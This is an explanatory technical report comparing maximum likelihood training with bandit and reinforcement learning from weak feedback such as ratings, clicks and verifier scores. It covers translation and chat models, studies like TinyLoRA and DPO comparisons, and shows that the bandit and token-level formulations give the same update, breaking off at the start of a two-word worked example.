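# Reinforcement learning and bandit learning from weak feedback: what each assumes when training language generators

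## Background: language generators, correct outputs and weak feedback

A language generator is a computer program that writes text in response to an input, such as a machine translation system, a chat model or a coding assistant. Developers improve a generator by training it, which means adjusting its numerical parameters. They can train it to become more likely to produce correct outputs supplied by a person or another trusted source, or they can have it produce its own outputs and train it on a score for each one. Researchers describe learning from scores with two mathematical models. Bandit learning treats the whole text as one choice that receives one score, while reinforcement learning treats the text, or an entire conversation, as a sequence of choices. The two models are equivalent for some training problems, but for others they make different assumptions about the effects of an output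 and about which part of it led to the score.

### How a generator produces text

A generator writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of tokens. At each step, a neural network takes in the input and all the tokens written so far, and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so every probability is positive and they add up to 1. The generator then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end token.

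Suppose the input is the German sentence "Das Haus ist klein", and imagine running the generator on it a thousand times, each time picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. If "The" has probability 0.8 at the first step, about 800 of the runs begin with "The". If "house" then has probability 0.9, some 720 runs continue with "house". Let "is" follow with probability 0.95, "small" with 0.5 and the end marker with 0.9, and about 308 of the thousand runs produce exactly "The house is small". The probability of the whole output is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.31. In general, for an input x and an output y of T tokens,

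$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the parameters and y with the subscript "<t" for all the tokens before position t. Multiplying probabilities can look like an assumption that the tokens are independent of one another. It isn't one, because each factor already takes the preceding tokens into account. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, notes that each factor depends on the complete history of the output, whereas traditional n-gram language models looked back only a limited distance. The formula has outlived the translation systems of that period: Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use the same product for large language models.

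With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, so no program can list them all and choose the best. In use, a generator may take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), keep a handful of promising partial texts and extend them in parallel (beam search), or draw each token at random, as in the thousand runs above (sampling). Sampling matters most for learning from scores because it lets the generator try outputs other than the one that is currently most probable.

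### Training on correct outputs

A gold output is a correct output from a person or another trusted source. In translation the usual gold output is a reference translation, the work of a professional translator or a skilled bilingual. Given many inputs with their gold outputs, the standard method looks for the parameters that make the gold outputs as probable as possible. The probability that a model assigns to the data is its likelihood, hence the name maximum likelihood training. In practice programmers work with the logarithm. A product of several hundred numbers below 1 is too small to handle comfortably, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token:

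$$J(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The outer sum runs over all pairs of an input and its gold output. Training raises J in many small steps, each in the direction that increases J fastest.

If "The house is small" is the gold output in the example, every token in it contributes a term. "Is" has probability 0.95 and contributes log 0.95, or about −0.05. "Small" has probability 0.5 and contributes about −0.69. A training step pushes up the number that the network computes for each gold token, with a strength equal to 1 minus the token's current probability, so the push on "small" is ten times the push on "is". The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "small" lowers the total probability of the other tokens at that position.

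During likelihood training, the network always continues from the gold tokens, even where it would have chosen differently. In use there are no gold tokens, so it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) describes this mismatch, called exposure bias, as a known weakness. Methods that score the generator's own outputs avoid it, though they may have other difficulties.

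Chat models go through likelihood training twice. Pretraining uses very large collections of ordinary text, with the next token in each text as the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model to give higher probability to gold outputs, which here are good answers to users' requests. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of an answer and the basis of following instructions.

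Researchers also use references to measure translation quality, most commonly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in some papers) for the overlap between a translation and a reference. BLEU takes the single words of the translation, then its runs of two, three and four words, and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. For "The house is little", with the reference "The house is small", the shares are 3 of 4 words, 2 of 3 pairs, 1 of 2 triples and 0 of 1 run of four. Because one share is zero, the geometric mean is zero, though few readers would call the translation worthless. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where one sentence with no matching run of four does not by itself make the score zero, and replace zero counts with small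 numbers when they need a score for a single sentence. BLEU still measures resemblance to one wording, so a gain in BLEU is only indirect evidence that the translations serve readers better.

### A judgement in place of a correct output

A shopper in Madrid is looking for a phone case on a website whose sellers write in English. The site shows her a product title that a machine has translated into Spanish. She reads no English, so she could not write the correct translation, but she can say whether the title made sense and led her to the case she wanted. She might give it four stars out of five, or she might click on it and buy the case. Kreutzer built much of her thesis on this situation. When she wrote it, Facebook and eBay were already asking users to rate machine translations, although outsiders could not tell whether either company used the ratings to improve its system.

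The four stars are a reward, a single number that measures how good an output or outcome was without specifying a better one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word to the psychology of animal learning, where a reward expressed how good an action was. Some papers instead use a loss, which is high when the output is bad. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.

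Weak feedback judges an output without supplying a correct one. Examples include ratings, clicks, a pass or fail from a test, and a statement that one of two translations is better. If the shopper's bilingual friend rewrote the title properly, the rewrite would be a gold output, which developers could use for likelihood training. Marking the wrong words in a translation tells the developer more than a star rating does, but Kreutzer still counts it as weak because the marks don't supply the right words.

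Researchers usually call a generator that learns from rewards a policy. It is the same network as before, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, or to each next token, given the input. Likelihood training aims to raise the probability of texts that someone else wrote, whereas training on rewards aims to raise the average reward of the texts the policy itself produces.

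The shopper saw only one title, so the developer can't learn directly from her four stars how she would have rated the other titles the system might have shown her, one of which might have earned five. This is bandit feedback, where the system receives a reward for the one output it produced and no information about the alternatives. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) note in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* that the learning algorithm has neither the correct output nor any record of what would have happened after a different choice.

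The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine, which has a lever and takes the player's money. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. A player who pulls the left lever learns what it paid on that pull, but never what the right one would have paid. In translation, each possible output corresponds to a lever. The shopper's website chose one output from an enormous number of possibilities and received four stars for it.

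Weak feedback and bandit feedback often occur together, but "weak" describes what the feedback contains, while "bandit" describes how many outputs it covers. A preference between two translations of the same sentence is weak feedback, but it covers two outputs. Sokolov and colleagues point out that such feedback costs twice as much to collect and that users may not always be able to give it. A program that tests code also gives weak feedback, since it returns only pass or fail, but a developer can run it on as many attempts at the same task as the budget allows.

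Researchers can simulate bandit feedback without recruiting users by hiding the reference translations from the learning algorithm and giving it only the BLEU score of the one translation it proposes. Sokolov and colleagues did this to adapt a translation system trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary. The algorithm learned to re-rank the old system's candidate translations rather than write new ones. BLEU rose from 25.8 to 27.1, while a system trained on news translations in the ordinary way reached 28.5, so a single number per sentence recovered a little under half of the gap. Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural networks and French-to-English translation, with larger gains of 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. In both experiments, the simulated feedback was always the same for the same translation, and it used the same measure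 by which the experimenters judged the system. Feedback from real users has neither property, so the results show that a system can learn from one number per output under favourable conditions, but not how well it would learn from people.

### Weak, noisy and automatic

Weak feedback in this report differs from "weak supervision" elsewhere in machine learning, which often means training on labels that are noisy, or that a program has produced by rules of thumb because careful human labels cost too much. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem may be right every time, but its feedback is still weak, because "incorrect" does not contain the correct answer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, uses "weak" this way when it contrasts "weak but scalable" rewards from automatic checking with the richer labels of supervised fine-tuning. A careless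 reference translation, by contrast, is a noisy gold output, which is a bad example to learn from but does supply an output.

Feedback can be both weak and noisy, and feedback from users often is. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model handled requests from simulated customers and learned each night from the attempts that had drawn an approving reaction. In one of the test environments, the customers could not see whether the model had completed their request. A second model read their reactions correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had expressed thanks. Because the customers could not tell success from failure, a detailed reaction would have been just as misleading as a plain yes.

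### From translation to chat models and agents

From about 2016, computer scientists at Heidelberg University worked out how learning to translate from correct outputs differs from learning from bandit feedback. They first used simulated users and then, in work collected in Kreutzer's thesis, ratings and clicks from eBay's customers. A separate line of research led to chat models. According to Lambert and colleagues, experimenters in 2019 asked people to choose among four continuations of a text, then trained a reward model to predict such judgements and score new outputs. Others applied the approach to summaries in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, and it became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, developers then replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program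 or model that checks whether an output is correct. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant way of training reasoning models after pretraining, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 of 2025 as a leading example. Most training still relies on data and simulated environments that developers prepare in advance, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), but feedback from live users is in use again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

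## What a correct output reveals and what a score reveals

A developer who wants better translations of "Das Haus ist klein" may have only the gold output, "The house is small". She may also have a metric, such as BLEU, that compares other translations with it. Without a gold output, she may have a program that scores any translation she submits, or only one user's rating of one translation. A learning algorithm can compute different things in these four situations, and several arguments for and against training on scores hold in only some of them.

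### Four levels of feedback

With only a gold output, the algorithm can train by likelihood, but it has no score for any other output. The data don't show, for example, that "The house is little" is a near miss and "The horse is small" is a blunder. An algorithm can infer some of the missing scores from the gold outputs. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour the rewards that would explain it. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. They extracted these rewards and used them to train the model further, which improved its results on tests of instruction following.

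A metric together with the gold output lets the algorithm score anything the generator might write. Researchers call this full information, because the algorithm could in principle find the reward of every output and compute the generator's average reward exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward for output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. There are too many to score, so in practice the algorithm scores only a sample. According to Kreutzer, most earlier work on reinforcement learning for translation had reference translations, and used rewards to fix weaknesses of likelihood training rather than to train without references.

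A reward model or a verifier can also score many outputs for one input without a complete gold output. If a generator makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and 4 pass, the algorithm can estimate the success rate on this problem and make those 4 attempts more probable. If all 16 fail, the scores show only that the attempts are wrong, whereas a gold output would have supplied a solution. But several solutions with hardly a phrase in common can all pass, while BLEU would give the highest score to the one closest to the reference.

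Bandit feedback is the least informative case, with one reward for one output. If a user gives the translation "The house is little" four stars, the algorithm can only compare that rating with the average rating for other sentences, which may have been easier to translate.

### How many bits each one carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a gold output of 20 tokens carries at most about 312 bits. A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit, and a rating from one to five stars carries at most about 2.3 bits.

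These figures are maximums. A score provides less information when its result is predictable. If one attempt in ten passes, the result provides 0.47 bits on average, and if one in a hundred passes, 0.08. A gold output also provides less information when the generator already makes it probable, because the amount is −log₂ of the probability. The generator in the earlier example gave "The house is small" a probability of 0.31, so that gold output provides 1.7 bits, against a maximum of 78 for four words and an end marker. For short sentences and a well-trained system, the two kinds of feedback can therefore provide similar amounts of information. The difference grows with output length, since every token of a gold output can add information while the score remains a single number.

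*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that for outputs of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning. The company's training run on mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the scores held at most 320,000 bits. By the same measure, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why it is puzzling that the method works, since a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive only one number, often just indicating success or failure.

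### Why most of the bits may be irrelevant

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that a demonstration contains many bits irrelevant to the task. A worked solution to a word problem, for example, contains the steps that lead to the right number, but also its author's phrasing, the order of the remarks and the choice between "so" and "therefore". The likelihood objective has a term for each token but doesn't indicate which tokens made the solution correct, so the model has to learn all of them.

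In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own k attempts at the same problem. These are full of accidental wording too, and without the scores they would hold no useful information about the task. If each attempt passes or fails, the scores add at most k bits per problem, but those bits bear directly on success. Over many attempts, the features that lead to correct answers coincide with high rewards, while phrasing that makes no difference appears about as often in failures as in successes, so its effects cancel out.

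If this is right, a model with very few adjustable parameters should be able to learn from scores but struggle to learn from demonstrations. Morris and colleagues tested the prediction with a method they call TinyLoRA. It freezes the network and changes each weight matrix W according to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + v_1 B_1 + v_2 B_2 + \dots + v_u B_u$$

where each B is a fixed matrix that combines the strongest directions of W with random numbers. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which the layers can share, so the whole update can be as small as one number.

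Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, solved 76 percent of the school-level word problems in GSM8K. With 13 trainable numbers, reinforcement learning raised this to 91 percent and supervised fine-tuning to 83 percent. With 120, the results were 95 and 84 percent respectively. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with a million or more trainable numbers. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than the ceiling for one 20-token sentence.

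The result fits the argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The paper suggests that the model may already have known the mathematics and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. The gain was smaller in a second set of experiments, which took its baseline figures from an earlier study. There the same model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 percent with 13 numbers trained. Some of the 15-point gain in the first set may therefore reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and across six tests the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 numbers, against 55.2 percent when all the parameters were trainable. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also used solutions that the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that its own outputs might give different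 results.

The effect is also uneven across models. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from four families and found that very crude feedback is enough for updates this small. They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries values for the few trainable numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With four or fewer numbers, the search improved the base and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-7B more than reinforcement learning did, and improved the other models about as much.

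Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes little in a model even when it can change every parameter. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a small add-on to the original model to reproduce the behaviour of models that had already been through reinforcement learning. With an add-on less than half a percent of its size, trained on 100 problems, the original model matched their accuracy. Because the add-on had a trained model to copy, the experiment shows that the change is small, but not that scores on 100 problems would be enough to find it. Together, these results support the idea that a score can be more useful per bit than a demonstration when the model can already produce good outputs and needs to produce them more often. Nearly all of the results are about mathematics, and they don't cover tasks where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

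### The case for weak feedback

The most practical reason to use scores is that reference translations require expert labour, and correcting a machine's output takes much the same expertise. Large collections of translated text exist for parliamentary debates, news commentary and patents, but people also want translations of product listings and private posts. For these, as Kreutzer argues, developers can turn to users like the shopper in Madrid, who can judge a translation they could not have written.

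Training on gold outputs also treats one correct answer as the only one. The best translation varies with context, but the generator is trained to reproduce a single reference. Suppose that after "The house is", it gives "small" a probability of 0.5, "little" 0.3 and "purple" 0.001. If the reference has "small", a training step pushes down the logit of every other token with a strength equal to that token's probability. The push is 0.3 for "little" and 0.001 for "purple", so the acceptable alternative is pushed down most. With plenty of data this evens out, because other translators will have written "little" and the generator learns how often each word occurs, but with a few hundred gold outputs it may not. When giving scores, a user who likes both translations can give both five stars.

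The training loss may also differ from the goal. If a translation omits "not", likelihood training counts the error as one improbable token among twenty, though the reader gets the opposite of the source's meaning. Rewards can measure the outcome that matters, even one that no one can express as a smooth function of the parameters, such as whether a program passes its tests. Kreutzer notes that systems trained directly on an evaluation metric usually score higher on it, but this is an advantage only if the metric is good.

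An output can also score higher than the reference. This is impossible when the reward measures similarity to the reference, because the reference then gets the highest possible reward even if it is clumsy. Users can rate a translation without a reference, so they may give a better translation more stars than they would give the professional's. However, users make mistakes, and their ratings are noisy.

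Likelihood training may also cause exposure bias, in which one error makes the next more likely because the generator has never trained on text that contains its own errors. During training it always continues from gold tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats teacher forcing as the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias as the symptom. Longer outputs contain more errors under any training method, even without exposure bias. For example, a generator that picks a bad token once in a hundred steps will make at least one error in about 18 percent of its 20-token outputs.

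Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had models continue passages written by people and passages the models had written themselves. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of human passages should have been much better. They were only somewhat better, and the damage did not seem to grow as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats likelihood training as a case of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, and applies an existing bound on how the learner's errors accumulate. By this measure the models did accumulate errors, and perplexity, the usual test of how well a model predicts text, did not reflect this. Both studies predate models that write thousands of tokens before they answer.

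*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) provides more recent evidence on a related question, whose text a model should learn from. Its goal was to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept the correct ones no longer than 3,500 tokens as gold outputs for ordinary likelihood training. When they drew fresh answers from the current model throughout training, its answers quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. When they collected the answers in advance, for as many questions as 50 steps of the fresh version would use, the answers became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially. Since both versions used the same loss, the difference must come from how recent the samples were. A pass or fail still decided which answers to keep, so the method partly trains on scores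 even though its loss is supervised.

### Can sampling add anything?

Chat-model developers often fit a reward model to a fixed collection of human preferences and then train the generator on the reward model's scores. The generator's samples add no human judgement to that collection. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Training the generator directly on the preferences would seem simpler and at least as good.

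Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first make this objection precise. A common model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two-stage training fits the reward r to the preferences, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus a bonus for randomness. That policy is

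$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp r(x, y')}$$

One-stage training replaces r with log p(y | x) from the start and fits the policy directly. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that are log-probabilities of some policy. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of the best-fitting policy. Exponentiating it gives that policy's probabilities, which already add up to 1, so the second stage returns the same policy as one-stage training.

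Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods in practice by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise posts. Both methods used the same starting model, the same preferences and the same optimiser, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of a better and a worse output. The one-stage version took its pairs from the human data. In the two-stage version, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest formed the pair. The two-stage version clearly won when judged by GPT-4o, and an extra round of it improved even a policy that had already been through one-stage training on the same preferences.

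Several explanations fit the evidence poorly. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty could not account for the difference. Nearly tripling the training set by adding posts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples made good parameters easier to find. The advantage also did not depend on a reward model having seen more varied data, since a round of two-stage training still improved the one-stage policy when all the summaries came from a single model. Reward models that scored whole summaries predicted preferences better than those built from token probabilities, even on familiar kinds of summary, but this did not explain why they would be easier to learn.

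The explanation that was not ruled out is that checking an output can be simpler than generating one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A learner can recognise a good route by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it needs to know the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging summaries is similarly simple, a modest number of preferences may be enough to learn that rule but not enough to learn directly how to write good summaries. Sampling then uses computation to turn the rule into a policy. This adds no information, but it narrows the search to policies that are good according to some simple rule.

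If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when generating is no harder than checking, and two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the two-stage method raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording appears in the same order in the output. Checking that requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. The two-stage method gave no improvement in this experiment. The ROUGE-L result is stronger evidence, because cutting summaries to two words also leaves little room for errors to build up or for other problems of long outputs. Reward models much smaller than the generator also picked out good summaries about as well as models of the same size, which further supports the account. All of this evidence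 comes from one task and one family of fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals.

The original objection also applies only when the scores come from a model fitted to a fixed dataset. When a unit test runs on a newly written program, or the shopper in Madrid rates a new title, the result adds information that the training data did not contain.

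### When demonstrations do nearly all the work

A score is not necessarily the better training signal when good demonstrations are available. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a failed training job for an AI system. Each task provides a broken configuration and log excerpts, and the model has to name the fault, work out related quantities and correct the settings. A program grades the answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

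In a pilot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.311 on the hard tasks before training. One pass through 1,200 gold answers raised this to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 0.314. Sagtani and Garg then decided to study what reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations instead, and wrote down the new analysis plan before the main experiment. That experiment used two passes through the gold answers, 60 steps of reinforcement learning, and an additional set of tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants.

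| Training | Hard tasks | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

For the task types chosen in advance, the extra stage added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard set, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On the unfamiliar variants it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, so there was probably a tiny gain.

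Sagtani and Garg suggest that this happened because GRPO, the algorithm they used, often had no score differences to learn from. GRPO samples several answers to the same task and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing when all the scores are the same. After supervised fine-tuning, the model tended to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it still fell short of full marks, three sampled answers all earned the same score. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast with GSM8K, where the untrained model already solved three in four problems and its attempts could include both successes and failures.

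Reinforcement learning might do better after supervised fine-tuning if the new tasks differ more from the old. In an unfinished draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on an arithmetic card game and tested it with changed values for the face cards. Its success rate peaked at 17.5 percent early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0 percent as fine-tuning continued, and recovered to 15.4 percent with reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on scores restored an ability that too much imitation had damaged, rather than creating a new one.

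Sagtani and Garg's study is too small to support more than a narrow conclusion. They trained one model of 3 billion parameters, with one algorithm, one random seed and a cautious learning rate. Training ran for 60 steps of 128 answers, or 7,680 scored attempts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had nearly 700 times as many. Without demonstrations, the gain on the hard tasks was 0.3 points after 15 steps and 1.6 after 60, so a longer run might well have gained more. The gold answers were perfect and took almost no effort to produce, because the program that generated the tasks also produced the solutions. For a small model and a short run under those conditions, a developer should start with the demonstrations and adopt reinforcement learning only if it improves on the fine-tuned model. The study does not show what to do when gold answers are scarce or faulty, the situation that originally led translation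 researchers to weak feedback.

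## One choice or many: what bandit learning and reinforcement learning assume

A developer who trains a generator on scores has to decide what counts as a choice. The website's generator wrote the Spanish product title token by token, but the shopper in Madrid rated the whole title four stars. Bandit learning and reinforcement learning use mathematical models of this task that differ in their assumptions about the consequences of an action.

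### Bandits and Markov decision processes

A multi-armed bandit extends the slot machine with two levers to any fixed set of actions, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The learner pulls one arm in each round and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm's distribution stays the same whatever the learner did before. The learner tries to maximize its total reward over all rounds, which is equivalent to minimizing regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

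Training on a single prompt fits this model. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) treats every possible response to the prompt as an arm. These arms are far more numerous than the levers of a slot machine and, unlike the levers, are related to one another. The reward can also be more informative than a payout, because once a response passes a verifier, we know that no other response is better.

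In a contextual bandit, the learner sees an input, the context, before it chooses an action. A news site, for example, sees who is visiting before it picks a story. In each round, a context x is drawn from a fixed distribution, the learner picks an action y, and it immediately receives the reward r(x, y). The goal is to maximize the average reward across contexts. The model assumes that actions have no effect on later contexts, so the story shown to one visitor doesn't influence who visits next. Kreutzer lists online advertising, news recommendation and clinical trials among the model's main practical successes.

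A Markov decision process drops that assumption. It has five parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s
- a reward function r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the path that led there. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The goal is the highest expected return, where the return of a trajectory is

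$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A robot crossing a room to reach a charger receives no reward for most of its steps, but each step changes the position from which it takes the next. A Markov decision process can represent such delayed consequences, unlike a bandit model. It comes from optimal control theory, and Lambert and colleagues point out that it is older than reinforcement learning as a field.

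| | Multi-armed bandit | Contextual bandit | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner sees before it chooses | Nothing new | A new input | The current state |
| Effect of an action on later inputs | None | None | Can change the next state |
| When rewards arrive | After every action | After every action | After any action, often only the last |
| What the learner maximises | Total reward over the rounds | Average reward over the inputs | Expected return of a trajectory |

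A contextual bandit is a Markov decision process in which every trajectory ends after one action, and a multi-armed bandit is a contextual bandit with only one starting state. Bandit learning is therefore a special case of reinforcement learning. The two differ in how they model a task, rather than being rival families of algorithms. Any algorithm for Markov decision processes also runs on a bandit problem, but using a bandit algorithm on a task with longer trajectories can fail badly. In the robot's place, a bandit learner would evaluate each step by its immediate reward, which is nearly always zero.

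### One translation, described twice

In the earlier example, a user might give "The house is small" four stars as a translation of "Das Haus ist klein". In the bandit description, the German sentence is the context, the complete English sentence is the action and the four stars are the reward. The description doesn't include how the generator puts a text together.

In a Markov decision process, each state consists of the input and the prefix, meaning the tokens written so far. Here the starting state is the German sentence alone. The first action adds the token "The" to the prefix, the second adds "house", and so on up to the fifth action, the end marker, which completes the trajectory. The first four actions earn 0 and the fifth earns four stars.

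The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of current language models in the same terms. It stresses that the transitions are deterministic, unlike in the usual applications of reinforcement learning. A robot's wheels may slip, but a token is always added to the end of the text. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy.

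A Markov model can describe a generator whose every token depends on all the earlier ones, because the state contains the whole prefix and so leaves out nothing that could affect what follows. But the state grows with every token, so some systems replace older text with a summary, which can drop a detail that matters later. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) likewise notes that compression alone does not ensure the Markov property.

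Kreutzer matched the bandit description to older statistical translation systems, which scored complete translations, and the reinforcement learning description to neural systems, which pick one token after another. When training uses only a single final score, however, both descriptions lead to the same basic update.

### Why both descriptions lead to the same update

This result holds whenever transitions are deterministic, the only reward comes at the end, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

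Start with the expected reward. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the probabilities of the transitions. Every transition here has probability 1, so

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times 1 = p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each text corresponds to exactly one trajectory, which has the same probability as the text. The rewards along the trajectory are all zero except the last, which is r(x, y), so its return equals the text's score. The bandit and reinforcement learning descriptions therefore have the same expected reward, which is the sum over all texts of each text's probability times its score.

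The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the expected reward. Because ∇ log p equals ∇p divided by p, the bandit description gives

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last expression is an average over texts that the policy generates. A learner can estimate it by sampling one text and multiplying that text's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, without needing the reward of any other text. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

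For a Markov decision process, the corresponding rule multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward still to come, and adds up the results. With a single undiscounted reward at the end, the reward still to come is r(x, y) at every step. The sum is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The right-hand side is the bandit update. The two agree for every sampled text and not merely on average.

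Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, derives the same result in more steps by expanding the expected reward of the starting state one token at a time. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the equivalence still holds when the learner subtracts a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Learning is still hard under either description because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one score for a long text does not identify which tokens were responsible for it.

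### A worked example with two words

Suppose the input is "nicht gut", the vocabulary contains only "not" and "good", and every output is two words long. The policy begins with "not" with probability 0.6. After "not", it writes "good" with probability 0.5. After "good", it writes "good" again with probability 0.8. A user gives 1 to "not good", 0.5 to the garbled "good not" and 0 to everything else.

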